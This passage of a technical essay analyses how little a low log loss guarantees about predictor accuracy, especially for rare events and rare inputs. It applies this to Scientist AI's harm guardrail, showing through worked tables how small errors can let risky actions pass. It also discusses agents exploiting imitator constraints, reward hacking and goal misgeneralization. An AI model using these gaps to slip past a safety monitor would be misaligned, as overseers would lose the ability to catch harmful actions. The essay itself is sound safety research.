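Pinsker's inequality is far from tight when the target is nearly certain. If one outcome is certain and the predictor gives it probability q₁, the KL divergence is −ln q₁ and the distance is 1 − q₁, so

TV = 1 − exp(−KL).

The distance shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, as it did in the earlier example where rain was certain. The last column of the table uses this formula, which Jensen's inequality extends to averages. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the distance is at most 0.0001, about 1/70 of the bound from Pinsker's inequality alone.

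Most questions fall somewhere between a coin toss and a certainty. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a refined Pinsker inequality that covers the whole range for two outcomes. If the KL divergence is at most ε, then

p − √(2pε) ≤ q ≤ p + √(2pε) + 2ε.

In the refined version of Pinsker's inequality, the main error term shrinks with the true probability p. If p is 0.001 and the KL divergence is 10⁻⁴ nats, the original inequality allows any forecast q from 0 to 0.0081, while the refined version narrows the range to 0.00055 to 0.00165. No formula gives the exact range, but Seldin points out that a binary search finds it easily because the KL divergence is convex in q. In this example, the exact range is 0.00062 to 0.00152.

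Seldin uses the same inequality to bound an unknown error rate from the rate in a sample of n cases. When the sample contains few or no errors, the uncertainty shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Estimating a probability to within a given margin therefore takes less evidence when it is near zero than when it is near a half.

The refined bound also works on average. If the event has probability p̄ averaged over all contexts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

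average |q − p| ≤ √(2p̄ε) + 2ε.

For questions whose answer is "yes" one time in a thousand, an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ limits the average error to 0.00065, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.0071. Near-optimal predictors can therefore differ less in probability when the answer is nearly certain than when it is uncertain, although they can differ more in log-odds.

### When the divergence is large

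Once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer restricts the distance, because its upper bound is then 1, the largest distance possible. At 10⁻⁴ nats per token, a text reaches this divergence after 20,000 tokens. The divergence can also be this large in a single context where a predictor is badly wrong.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit in such cases:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(p||q))).

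The proof uses the smaller and the larger of pᵢ and qᵢ for each outcome. The smaller values sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least (Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))². By Jensen's inequality, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is at least exp(−KL/2), so 1 − TV² is at least exp(−KL).

This bound is tighter than Pinsker's once the KL divergence exceeds about 1.59 nats. At 5 nats it allows a distance of 0.997, which is nearly total disagreement. The two distributions must still overlap slightly, because a predictor that gave zero probability to everything that can happen would have infinite loss.

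The same two steps give the exact limit on how far apart two near-optimal predictors can be. Whatever the target p is, the average of KL(p||q) and KL(p||q′) is at least −ln Σ√(qᵢq′ᵢ). It follows that

average TV(q, q′) ≤ √(1 − exp(−2ε)).

For small ε, this bound is almost the same as √(2ε), but it never exceeds 1. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.426, compared with 0.447 for √(2ε). At ε = 1 it is 0.93, while √(2ε) gives a meaningless 1.41. No better bound is possible in general, because two predictors that err equally in opposite directions about a fair coin reach it exactly.

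### Whether another loss would do better

The square root makes these guarantees weak. Bao and Takatsu prove that no loss in a broad class of proper losses avoids it by making the distance from the target shrink in proportion to the excess loss for every target.

They first show that the distance must go to zero with the excess loss if and only if the loss is strictly proper. They then study how fast the distance shrinks for the worst-case target, and show that for a certain class of losses, no guaranteed bound on the distance can shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. This class includes every strongly proper loss whose lowest achievable expected loss varies continuously with the target. It also includes losses that are strictly but not strongly proper, if their curvature behaves regularly at short distances.

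With two outcomes, we should expect this because the lowest achievable expected loss is a concave function of p, and a concave function has a finite second derivative at almost every point. At any such target, the excess loss close to the minimum is at most a constant times the squared error. A designer could make the excess loss grow faster at a few chosen probabilities by putting kinks in the function there, but could not do this at every probability. The linear rate when the outcome is certain does not contradict the theorem, because it applies only to targets at the edge of the range.

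Other losses could still have better constants. Beretta and colleagues calculate the best possible ones for the Tsallis losses, a family indexed by a number α. Log loss is the case α = 1, and α = 2 is the Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For K possible outcomes, they find the largest C such that

excess loss ≥ 2C × TV².

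For log loss, C = 1 for any number of outcomes K. For the Brier score, C is 1/K when K is even and slightly more when K is odd. When α is above 2 and there are three or more outcomes, no positive C works.

With a vocabulary as large as a language model's, a predictor can be far from the true distribution in TV distance and still have a tiny excess Brier score. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be any of 25,000 tokens, and a predictor spreads its probability evenly over the full vocabulary of 50,000. Half its probability is on tokens that cannot occur, so the TV distance is 0.5. Its excess log loss is 0.69 nats, but its excess Brier score is only 0.00001.

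Values of α below 1 give C = 2^(1−α), which is larger than for log loss and also independent of K. Part of this advantage is only a difference in scale, since multiplying any loss by ten multiplies C by ten without changing which predictors do well. But at α = 0, if one of the outcomes is impossible, the expected loss has no minimum because it falls without limit as the forecast for that outcome approaches zero.

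Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that when there are two outcomes, a predictor with a small excess log loss also has a small excess under a broad class of other losses. The class contains every loss that is strictly proper, smooth, convex in the forecast, and zero when the forecast gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs. The excess under any such loss is at most the excess log loss times a constant that depends on that loss.

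Painsky and Wornell's test on Australian weather forecasts shows that the converse is false. They scored 33,134 forecasts of rain from three days in April 2016. The mean squared error was 0.0676, but the log loss was infinite because it had rained in several places where the forecast chance was zero. They then adjusted the forecasts with a simple logistic regression, fitted to January data by minimizing log loss. The log loss fell to 0.234 nats, while the squared error barely changed, to 0.0675. At the weather bureau's threshold of 0.35, the share of wrong yes-or-no forecasts rose only from 8.98% to 9.01%.

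Painsky and Wornell describe slower convergence as the drawback of this universality, since the excess log loss goes to zero no faster than the excess under these other losses as the forecast approaches the truth. Slower convergence is an advantage for anyone who wants a small near-optimal set, because a loss that stays high until the forecast is close to the truth rules out more predictors. This evidence suggests that switching to another standard loss would do little to shrink the set, and that with many outcomes the Brier score would make it far larger.

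### Comparing two predictors without knowing the target

The bounds so far all depend on ε, which is usually unknown. Anyone can measure how much two predictors disagree by giving them the same inputs. It is harder to know in advance how much a predictor would disagree with a second one trained independently on data from the same source. Researchers call disagreement between models of similar accuracy predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect.

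Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, bound this disagreement by comparing both models with their average. They begin with squared error. For two models f₁ and f₂ with average f̄, and with MSE for mean squared error,

average of (f₁ − f₂)² = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)).

Randomness in the outcomes adds the same unavoidable error to all three terms, and this error cancels. In the town, the two forecasters have mean squared errors of 0.13000 and 0.13578, and the average of their forecasts has 0.13005. The formula gives a mean squared disagreement of 0.0114, which matches a direct calculation from their forecasts.

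Two models can therefore disagree substantially only if averaging them would reduce the error substantially. If both are already close to the best error achievable in some class of models, and the class contains their average, they must nearly agree. The average of two neural networks with n internal nodes each is a network with 2n nodes. Eaton and colleagues deduce that if two networks of size n are both within τ of the lowest error possible at that size, their mean squared disagreement is at most

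4 × (lowest error at size n − lowest error at size 2n + τ).

Developers can estimate the first two terms by training models of both sizes, although training may not find the best network of either size. If the lowest error follows a power law in model size, as scaling studies find, the gap between these terms shrinks like n^(−γ). Eaton and colleagues cite typical values of γ between 0.05 and 0.5. To halve the bound on disagreement (ignoring τ), a developer would need a network four times as large if γ = 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ = 0.05.

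Agreement of this kind does not imply accuracy. Eaton and colleagues give an example in which each learner combines k models drawn at random from a large pool. Almost every model is useless, but a tiny fraction predict perfectly. Until k is large enough that a learner will probably draw a perfect model, adding models hardly reduces the error, so two learners agree closely while both predict badly.

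Eaton and colleagues extend the result to other losses by assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction for each possible outcome. Log loss satisfies this assumption when there are two outcomes and the prediction is a probability. It does not when the prediction is a logit, as shown earlier. It also does not when there are three or more outcomes, because log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and not on how the remaining probability is divided among the others.

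But log loss has an exact identity of its own, which needs no assumption about curvature. Take two predictors q and q′, and let q̄ be the average of their probabilities. When outcome y happens, the average of their two losses exceeds the loss of q̄ by

½(−ln q(y) − ln q′(y)) + ln( (q(y) + q′(y))/2 ) = ln cosh( ½ ln( q(y)/q′(y) ) ).

Here cosh t is (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, so the right-hand side is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows with the ratio between them. If both predictors have an excess loss of at most ε, their average loss is at most ε above the minimum. The loss of q̄ cannot be below the minimum. So, in expectation over contexts and outcomes,

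average of ln cosh( ½ ln( q(y)/q′(y) ) ) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side can be computed from just the two predictors and a record of outcomes, so the inequality can be used to put a lower limit on an unknown ε. For the two forecasters in the town, the average is 0.0079 nats, so at least one of them has an excess loss of 0.0079 nats or more. Their actual excess losses are much higher, at 0.046 and 0.045, mainly because both forecasters give rain too little probability on overcast mornings, and comparing them cannot reveal an error they share. The method also requires outcomes drawn from the target distribution, so it can't be used directly in Scientist AI, where the target is a posterior and real outcomes come from the world.

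The quantity ln cosh(½ ln(q/q′)) is about one eighth of the squared difference in log-probability when two predictors nearly agree, and it grows linearly with the difference when they disagree strongly. This limits how often they can give very different probabilities to what actually happens.

| Ratio between the two probabilities for what happened | Share of cases at ε = 0.01, at most | Share of cases at ε = 10⁻⁴, at most |
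|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 17% | 0.17% |
| 10 or more | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| 100 or more | 0.62% | 0.0062% |

Pinsker's inequality could not give this table because it limits the differences between probabilities, not their ratios. But the limit on ratios applies to an average that weights each outcome by how often it occurs. Suppose a tornado has a chance of one in a million, and one forecaster gives it that probability while another gives it one in a billion. Their disagreement adds less than three millionths of a nat to the average.

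## How wrong the odds of an improbable outcome can be

If a tornado has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a forecaster who puts the chance at one in a billion is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but her expected log loss rises by only about 0.000006 nats. A forecaster who puts it at one in a thousand is wrong by the same factor in the other direction, and his expected log loss rises by about 0.001 nats, or 170 times as much. So a low log loss is much better evidence that a predictor doesn't overestimate the probability of unlikely dangers than that it doesn't underestimate it.

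### The cost of being wrong by a given factor

Take a single context and an outcome with a small true probability δ, and let q be the predictor's probability for it. The excess loss in this context is

KL = δ ln(δ/q) + (1−δ) ln( (1−δ)/(1−q) ).

When both probabilities are small, ln(1−q) is close to −q and ln(1−δ) is close to −δ, so the second term is about q − δ. Setting q = δ/r for a report that is too low by a factor r, and q = rδ for one that is too high by the same factor, gives

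cost of reporting δ/r ≈ δ(ln r − 1 + 1/r)

cost of reporting rδ ≈ δ(r − 1 − ln r).

| Factor r | Cost of reporting δ/r, in units of δ | Cost of reporting rδ, in units of δ | Ratio of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 168 |

Underestimating a small probability by a factor of r adds expected log loss that grows only with the logarithm of r, while overestimating it by the same factor adds loss that grows roughly in proportion to r. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a tornado has a slightly higher loss on every day without one. If she understates the risk, her loss is slightly lower on those days and is ln r nats higher only when a tornado comes. Overestimating a small risk tenfold adds as much expected loss as underestimating it about 2,200-fold.

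The asymmetry reverses if we measure errors as differences instead of factors. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that when two yes-or-no forecasts miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions, expected log loss is lower for the one with higher entropy, meaning the one closer to an even chance. If the true probability is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0019 and 0.0001 both miss by 0.0009, but the higher one adds 0.0003 nats to the expected loss and the lower one adds 0.0014. This is little reassurance, because a forecast can be too low by any factor while missing by less than δ.

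Other losses penalize overestimates and underestimates in different proportions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a family of losses whose expected value rises at the rate |t − δ| × t^(−a) as the forecast t moves away from δ. For small probabilities, log loss behaves like the case a = 1, where their formulas give the two increases in expected loss above. They prove that at a = 3/2, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor raise the expected loss equally. Overestimates raise it more when a is below 3/2, and underestimates raise it more when a is above 3/2. Squared error is the case a = 0, where overestimating by a factor of r raises the expected loss r² times as much as underestimating by the same factor.

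At a = 2 the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss, which swaps the two expressions in brackets and drops the δ in front of them. Its value depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it for this reason, and gives the example of an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ when the truth is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which squared error would barely penalize. The penalty under log loss would also be tiny, about 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

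The choice of a can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating the chance, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, that a small language model ranks a particular token first. With a = 3/2, their own method beat an older one on two of three models and tied on the third. With a = 2, the older method, which tends to overestimate, won.

### One in a million

Suppose a predictor has an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats in a context where the outcome's true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the probability it reports is off by a factor of r. If the report is too high, r − 1 − ln r can be at most 100, so r can be at most about 106 and the report at most about 1.06 × 10⁻⁴. If the report is too low, ln r − 1 can be at most 100, so r can be as large as e¹⁰¹ and the report as low as 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

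For practical purposes, a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ means the outcome cannot happen. Yet it differs from the true probability of 10⁻⁶ by only about one millionth, while the highest permitted report, 10⁻⁴, differs by about a hundred times as much. In log-odds, the true value is −13.8 and the permitted range is −115 to −9.2.

| Excess loss in this context (nats) | Lowest possible report | Highest possible report |
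|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |

The possible error depends on how the excess loss in the one context, here written ε, compares with δ. When ε is much larger than δ, the predictor can report a probability as low as about δ × exp(−1 − ε/δ). When ε is much smaller than δ, the report can be off by a factor of at most about exp(√(2ε/δ)) in either direction. So a developer who wants trustworthy odds for one-in-a-million events needs an excess loss well below a millionth of a nat in the contexts where those odds matter.

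### Decisions that depend on the ratio

For many uses, confusing a probability of 10⁻⁶ with one of 10⁻⁵⁰ does almost no harm. A small average absolute error is enough for guessing the more probable outcome, as shown earlier. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that it is also enough for choosing among a few candidates. If someone uses predicted scores between 0 and 1 to pick the best of N candidate answers, the expected shortfall in the true score is at most N times the average absolute error.

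Such an error does harm when the stakes are large enough to make up for the small probability. Suppose an inspection costs €1,000 and would prevent a dam failure costing €10 billion. The inspection is worth paying for if the chance of failure is above 10⁻⁷. If the true chance is 10⁻⁶, the expected damage is €10,000, and skipping the inspection loses €9,000 on average. A predictor that reports 5 × 10⁻⁸ leads the owner to skip it, though the error raises the predictor's expected log loss by only about two millionths of a nat.

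Earthquake forecasters face a similar problem. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compare log loss with the Brier score for an event with a true probability of 0.001. They chose this value to resemble an estimate made for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the destructive earthquake there. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, but its expected log loss is infinite. Serafini and colleagues argue that the score should fit the task, and that log loss may suit alarm systems better because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

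I think they are right about which of the two is better, but log loss still gives only a small penalty for getting the odds of an improbable outcome badly wrong. If the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001, which might leave an alarm silent, adds 0.0014 nats to the expected log loss, and a forecast of 0.01, which might set off a false alarm, adds 0.0067.

### The guardrail in Scientist AI

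The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose depends on ratios by design. The designers first specify a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and the probability if the system returns no prediction. The surrounding code converts both to log-odds and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by at least a threshold α.

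Suppose that, according to the posterior, releasing an answer raises the risk of H from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. The log-odds rise by 6.9, so a guardrail with α = 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in the odds, should withhold the answer. But if the Predictor outputs 10⁻⁶ in both cases, the calculated increase is zero, and a guardrail with any positive threshold releases the answer.

The Predictor's error adds no log loss on the question about abstaining, where 10⁻⁶ is correct, and about 0.006 nats on the question about release. The average loss weights each question by its share of training, so if the release question's share is one in a thousand, the error adds about six millionths of a nat to the average.

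The guardrail depends only on the difference between two reports, so a predictor can also defeat it in ways that add less log loss. The table gives the total log loss added over both questions, before weighting.

| Error | Reported risk if the system abstains | Reported risk if it releases | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Understate the risk of release | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0059 |
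| Overstate the risk of abstaining | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0.00099 |
| Report the average both times | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00069 |
| Keep the increase just under tenfold | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00009 |

Overstating the risk of abstaining adds little log loss because the added loss scales with the true probability, which is a thousand times lower for abstaining than for release. In the last row, an error that adds less than 10⁻⁴ nats lets a thousandfold increase in risk past a guardrail set to stop tenfold increases. A separate limit on the reported risk of release of, say, 10⁻⁴ would catch the last three errors and miss only the one that adds the most log loss.

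The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues covers only harms that require either many deviations from the posterior on guardrail questions or very large ones. A low loss does not rule out the second kind, because a deviation can be very large in log-odds yet add very little to the loss. Their argument therefore has to rest on Predictors with such deviations being rare among those with a similar loss.

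Their accuracy results don't rule this out at any given stage of training either, because the results concern absolute error. A Predictor fails their test of caution at level ρ if, for instance, it reports a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a Predictor that reports 10⁻⁶ for a risk of 10⁻³ passes. The full definition covers every ρ, but only in the limit of unlimited training.

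Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing conservative thresholds to allow for the remaining error. This is hard to do when the risks are small. If the Predictor's probabilities may be off by 0.001, the true risk could be 0.001 when the reported risk is 10⁻⁶. The guardrail would then need a safety margin of 6.9 in log-odds on the release estimate alone, and with that margin it would withhold almost everything.

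### What clipping fixes

If the posterior risk of H were exactly zero when the system abstains, its log-odds would be minus infinity, and any nonzero risk from releasing an answer would count as an infinite increase. Bengio and colleagues therefore clip probabilities before converting them to log-odds, replacing anything below a small fixed number κ with κ and anything above 1 − κ with 1 − κ.

Clipping also removes some false alarms. Suppose a Predictor reports a risk of 10⁻⁵⁰ for abstaining and 10⁻¹² for release. Log loss hardly constrains reports this small, so the ratio between them may be meaningless. Without clipping, the guardrail would still measure an increase of 87 in log-odds. With clipping at κ = 10⁻⁹, it would measure no increase.

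But clipping can't recover the true risk when the Predictor's estimate is too low. If the Predictor assigns 10⁻⁵⁰ to a release whose true risk is 10⁻³, clipping at 10⁻⁹ raises the estimate to 10⁻⁹, which is still too low by a factor of a million. A higher κ would hide real increases in risk. At κ = 10⁻⁶, clipping would erase a rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which might matter a great deal if the catastrophe were large enough.

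### When the denied event happens

Log loss does heavily penalize giving a very low probability to an event that then occurs. On the day of the tornado, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ loses 115 nats, against 13.8 for one who gave the correct 10⁻⁶. The penalty has no upper limit. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before reporting them. It certainly gives them more reason than the Brier score does. Reporting 10⁻⁹ instead of the correct 10⁻⁶ raises expected log loss by about six millionths of a nat, but raises expected Brier score by only about 10⁻¹².

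Because log loss has no upper limit, training that can choose only among imperfect predictors can reject one that is almost always right. For example, one predictor might be certain and correct in all but one context in a million, where it is certain and wrong, while another always assigns 50%. The first has infinite log loss and the second has 0.69 nats, so training would choose the second. Li and colleagues prove that minimizing log loss can select a predictor with a large average error even when the class of available predictors contains one with almost none. Their guarantee for log loss requires every predictor in the class to keep its probabilities at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

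The penalty also can't correct a forecaster until an improbable event occurs. If the event's daily probability is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that it never occurs in 100,000 days of records. In that case, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ scores slightly better, by a millionth of a nat a day, than one who gave the correct probability. The chance of seeing the event at least once reaches 95% after about three million days.

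The starting point of training offers some protection against dangerous underestimates. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the Predictor's log-odds start near zero, its reports start near 50%. The slope of the expected loss in log-odds is q − δ, so on a question trained in isolation, the report would fall towards δ from above, and stopping early would leave it too high. But because a neural network uses the same weights for many questions, learning from thousands of harmless answers that harm is very unlikely may push its estimate for a dangerous answer below the true risk. Once the estimate is too low, the slope pulling it back up is never steeper than δ.

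The target for Scientist AI is the posterior, so a catastrophe's probability can count in the loss even if the catastrophe never happens. But training must still include the question and compare the Predictor's answer with something that reflects the posterior. If the comparison used random draws from the posterior, a harm with a probability of 10⁻³ would appear in about one in a thousand draws for that question, and a harm with a probability of 10⁻⁶ in about one in a million.

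## How the whole error can sit on rare inputs

Excess loss is an average over contexts, so a predictor's entire error can fall in a few of them. If those contexts are rare enough, the predictor can be completely wrong about them and still have a near-optimal loss. The tornado examples involved improbable outcomes, but here the outcome may be certain once the rare context occurs.

### Excess loss as a budget

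We can treat ε as a budget of error. Take any set of contexts that makes up a share f of the training distribution. An average error of k nats inside the set uses up f × k of the budget, and the errors elsewhere cannot be negative. Hence

average KL in the set ≤ ε/f

and, by Pinsker's inequality,

average TV in the set ≤ √(ε/(2f)).

The second bound reaches 1 when f = ε/2, so it rules nothing out for rarer sets. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit there, but it is very close to 1. The second bound and the one for stakes below are short derivations made for this discussion, not published theorems.

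The table shows what an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats allows. The values in the last column hold if the outcome is certain in every context in the set and the predictor gives it the same probability each time.

| Share of contexts in the set | Average KL, at most (nats) | Average TV, at most | Lowest probability for a certain outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.99 |
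| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.99998 | 0.000045 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | almost exactly 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Suppose a predictor is exactly right except in one context in a billion, where the outcome is certain but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. The loss there is ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, so the average excess loss is 10⁻⁹ × 13.8, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. A predictor that always gives a fair coin a 0.5001 probability of heads has a higher excess loss, 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. If the first predictor gave the certain outcome a probability of 10⁻¹² instead, its excess loss would only double.

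A test on a million random contexts would have a 99.9% chance of including none of the bad ones, but deployment might well include some. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a billion queries a day from the training distribution, the predictor above would fail about once a day. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same problem with training for average performance in general. Its example is an AI assistant that is usually safe but would be catastrophic if it ever suggested an action that led to large-scale harm.

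### Adding the stakes

Errors matter more in some contexts than in others. Write w(x) for the stakes in context x, so that a TV distance of t there counts as w(x) × t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then Pinsker's,

average of w × TV ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of TV²) ≤ √(average of w² × ε/2).

If the stakes are 1 everywhere, this is the familiar bound √(ε/2). Suppose instead that only one context in a million matters, and that w is a million there and zero elsewhere. The average stake is still 1, but the average of w² is now a million. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the bound is 7.1, which is useless because the weighted error cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when ε is below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Bringing it down to 0.01 requires an excess loss of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats when the stakes are even.

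The bound depends on the average square of the stakes, which the rarest, highest-stakes contexts can dominate. Suppose one context in ten has stakes of 10, one in a hundred has stakes of 100, and so on. Each tier adds the same amount to the average stake, but adds ten times as much to the average square as the tier before it.

This is a worst case, but errors will tend to be larger where the stakes are high if catastrophes are rare in the training data. A rare context contributes little to the training loss, so training corrects errors there slowly. If errors were unrelated to the stakes, the weighted error would be the average stake times the average error, and rare contexts would need no special treatment, but that assumption seems optimistic.

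### Deployment inputs with a different distribution

An average over the training distribution can become something close to a worst case if deployment uses other inputs. Suppose no context is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, and the right answers have not changed. Each context's contribution to the average then grows by a factor of at most C, so

average KL in deployment ≤ C × ε.

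In the town with two kinds of morning, 20% of mornings were overcast. Suppose the forecasters move to a town where 80% are overcast but the same rain probabilities hold for each kind of morning, so C is 4. The second forecaster's excess loss rises from 0.045 nats to 0.179, exactly four times as much, because her whole error was on overcast mornings. The first forecaster's rises from 0.046 to 0.073. Someone who chose the second forecaster for her slightly better record would now have the one with more than twice the excess loss.

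For the predictor that fails in one context in a billion, C could be as large as a billion if deployment consisted only of those contexts, and the excess loss would then be the full 13.8 nats. This kind of shift is one reason *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives for studying outputs too rare to find by sampling. If deployment includes contexts that never occur in training, C is infinite and there is no bound.

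*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by maximising a reward. In its running example, a mouse in a maze is meant to reach the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so if the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of training mazes, always going to the corner reduces the average return by at most α. Some policy within ε of the best average return therefore always goes to the corner whenever α ≤ ε. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, that policy will usually miss it, even though it navigates as well as it did in training.

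The same argument applies to log loss, except that log loss penalizes confident failures more heavily. A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million in a fraction α of contexts adds 13.8α to its average loss, while the mouse adds at most α. Log loss is therefore about 14 times stricter, but that makes little difference when α is 10⁻⁹.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist among the near-optimal ones, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which policy training would tend to produce. But in their experiments with simulated grid worlds, standard training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Training on mazes picked by an adversary worked better but still sometimes failed.

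### Inputs chosen by an adversary or a planner

An adversary who can choose the input needs only one bad context. For a single context x, the budget argument limits the KL divergence only to ε/D(x), which is enormous for almost any particular 20-token string. Low average loss therefore gives almost no protection against someone searching for failures. Bengio and colleagues put adversarial queries outside the scope of their results, but they expect some robustness to instructions embedded in untrusted text, because their pipeline records such text as something a source said and never as an instruction.

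Selection can do the same damage without an adversary. Suppose a planner ranks a million possible actions by their predicted chance of success. For all but one of them, the true and predicted chances are both 0.5. For the remaining action, the true chance is 0.01 and the prediction is 0.99. Averaged over the actions, the excess loss is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. But the planner picks the action with the highest prediction, which is always the mistaken one, so it succeeds 1% of the time when a random choice would have succeeded 50% of the time. The bound of Li, Han and Jun mentioned earlier, which multiplies the average error by the number of candidates, is 0.98 here, large enough to permit this failure.

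*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes how reward hacking can occur when developers fit a reward model to people's preferences among one set of responses, then optimise a language model against it, which produces a different set. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer longer answers, optimisation can lead to needlessly long answers that score well but don't help users.

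Even a perfect predictor can be a poor constraint on an optimiser. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximise a reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to a predictor that imitates a trusted person. Developers fine-tune language models in much the same way. Training the imitator makes KL(trusted||imitator) small, and the constraint makes KL(agent||imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent||trusted). Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(trusted||imitator) is about 0.001 nats and KL(agent||imitator) is zero, but KL(agent||trusted) is infinite.

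Their main theorem concerns new situations. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, a Bayesian imitator must also consider a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event that has not yet happened, and pursues the reward from then on. Both hypotheses fit any data from before the event equally well, so if the variant takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator keeps giving it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue the reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about Δ bits, however much data the imitator has seen and however safe the person is.

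More data helps only because events that have never happened become harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator, and the agent exploited the imitator's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviours. They call the result bad, though not catastrophic.

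The imitator in this theorem has no excess loss, so a smaller ε would not help. A predictor that can ask for help instead of guessing might do better. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator for help. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under this imitator has an upper bound. The method is intractable as it stands, so nobody can yet test it as a constraint on an agent.

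Scientist AI uses its Predictor in a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm. Uncertainty about harm should make the guardrail withhold an action, whereas an imitator's uncertainty about a person gives an agent more freedom. The exploit of Cohen and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over directly, but the planner example does. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to combine the guardrail with an untrusted agent, though they leave the safety of such agentic systems to later work. If that agent keeps proposing actions until one passes, the process selects for actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates.

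### Long outputs

Because KL divergence adds up along a text, small errors can become large ones: 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives 10 nats.

A predictor can be almost completely wrong about an event that depends on the whole text even when its error is spread evenly across tokens, with no rare contexts involved. Suppose each token is a fair coin toss and the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.57. Per toss, the divergence is 0.01 nats and the TV distance is only 0.07. Over 1,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is 570 under the predictor, but the true expectation is 500. The true chance of more than 535 heads is about 1%, and the predictor gives it a probability of about 99%.

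Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that this growth with length can be unavoidable. Even for a language model with a single adjustable parameter, every method of choosing its value will, on some data distributions, give a divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the length of the texts and n is the number of training texts.

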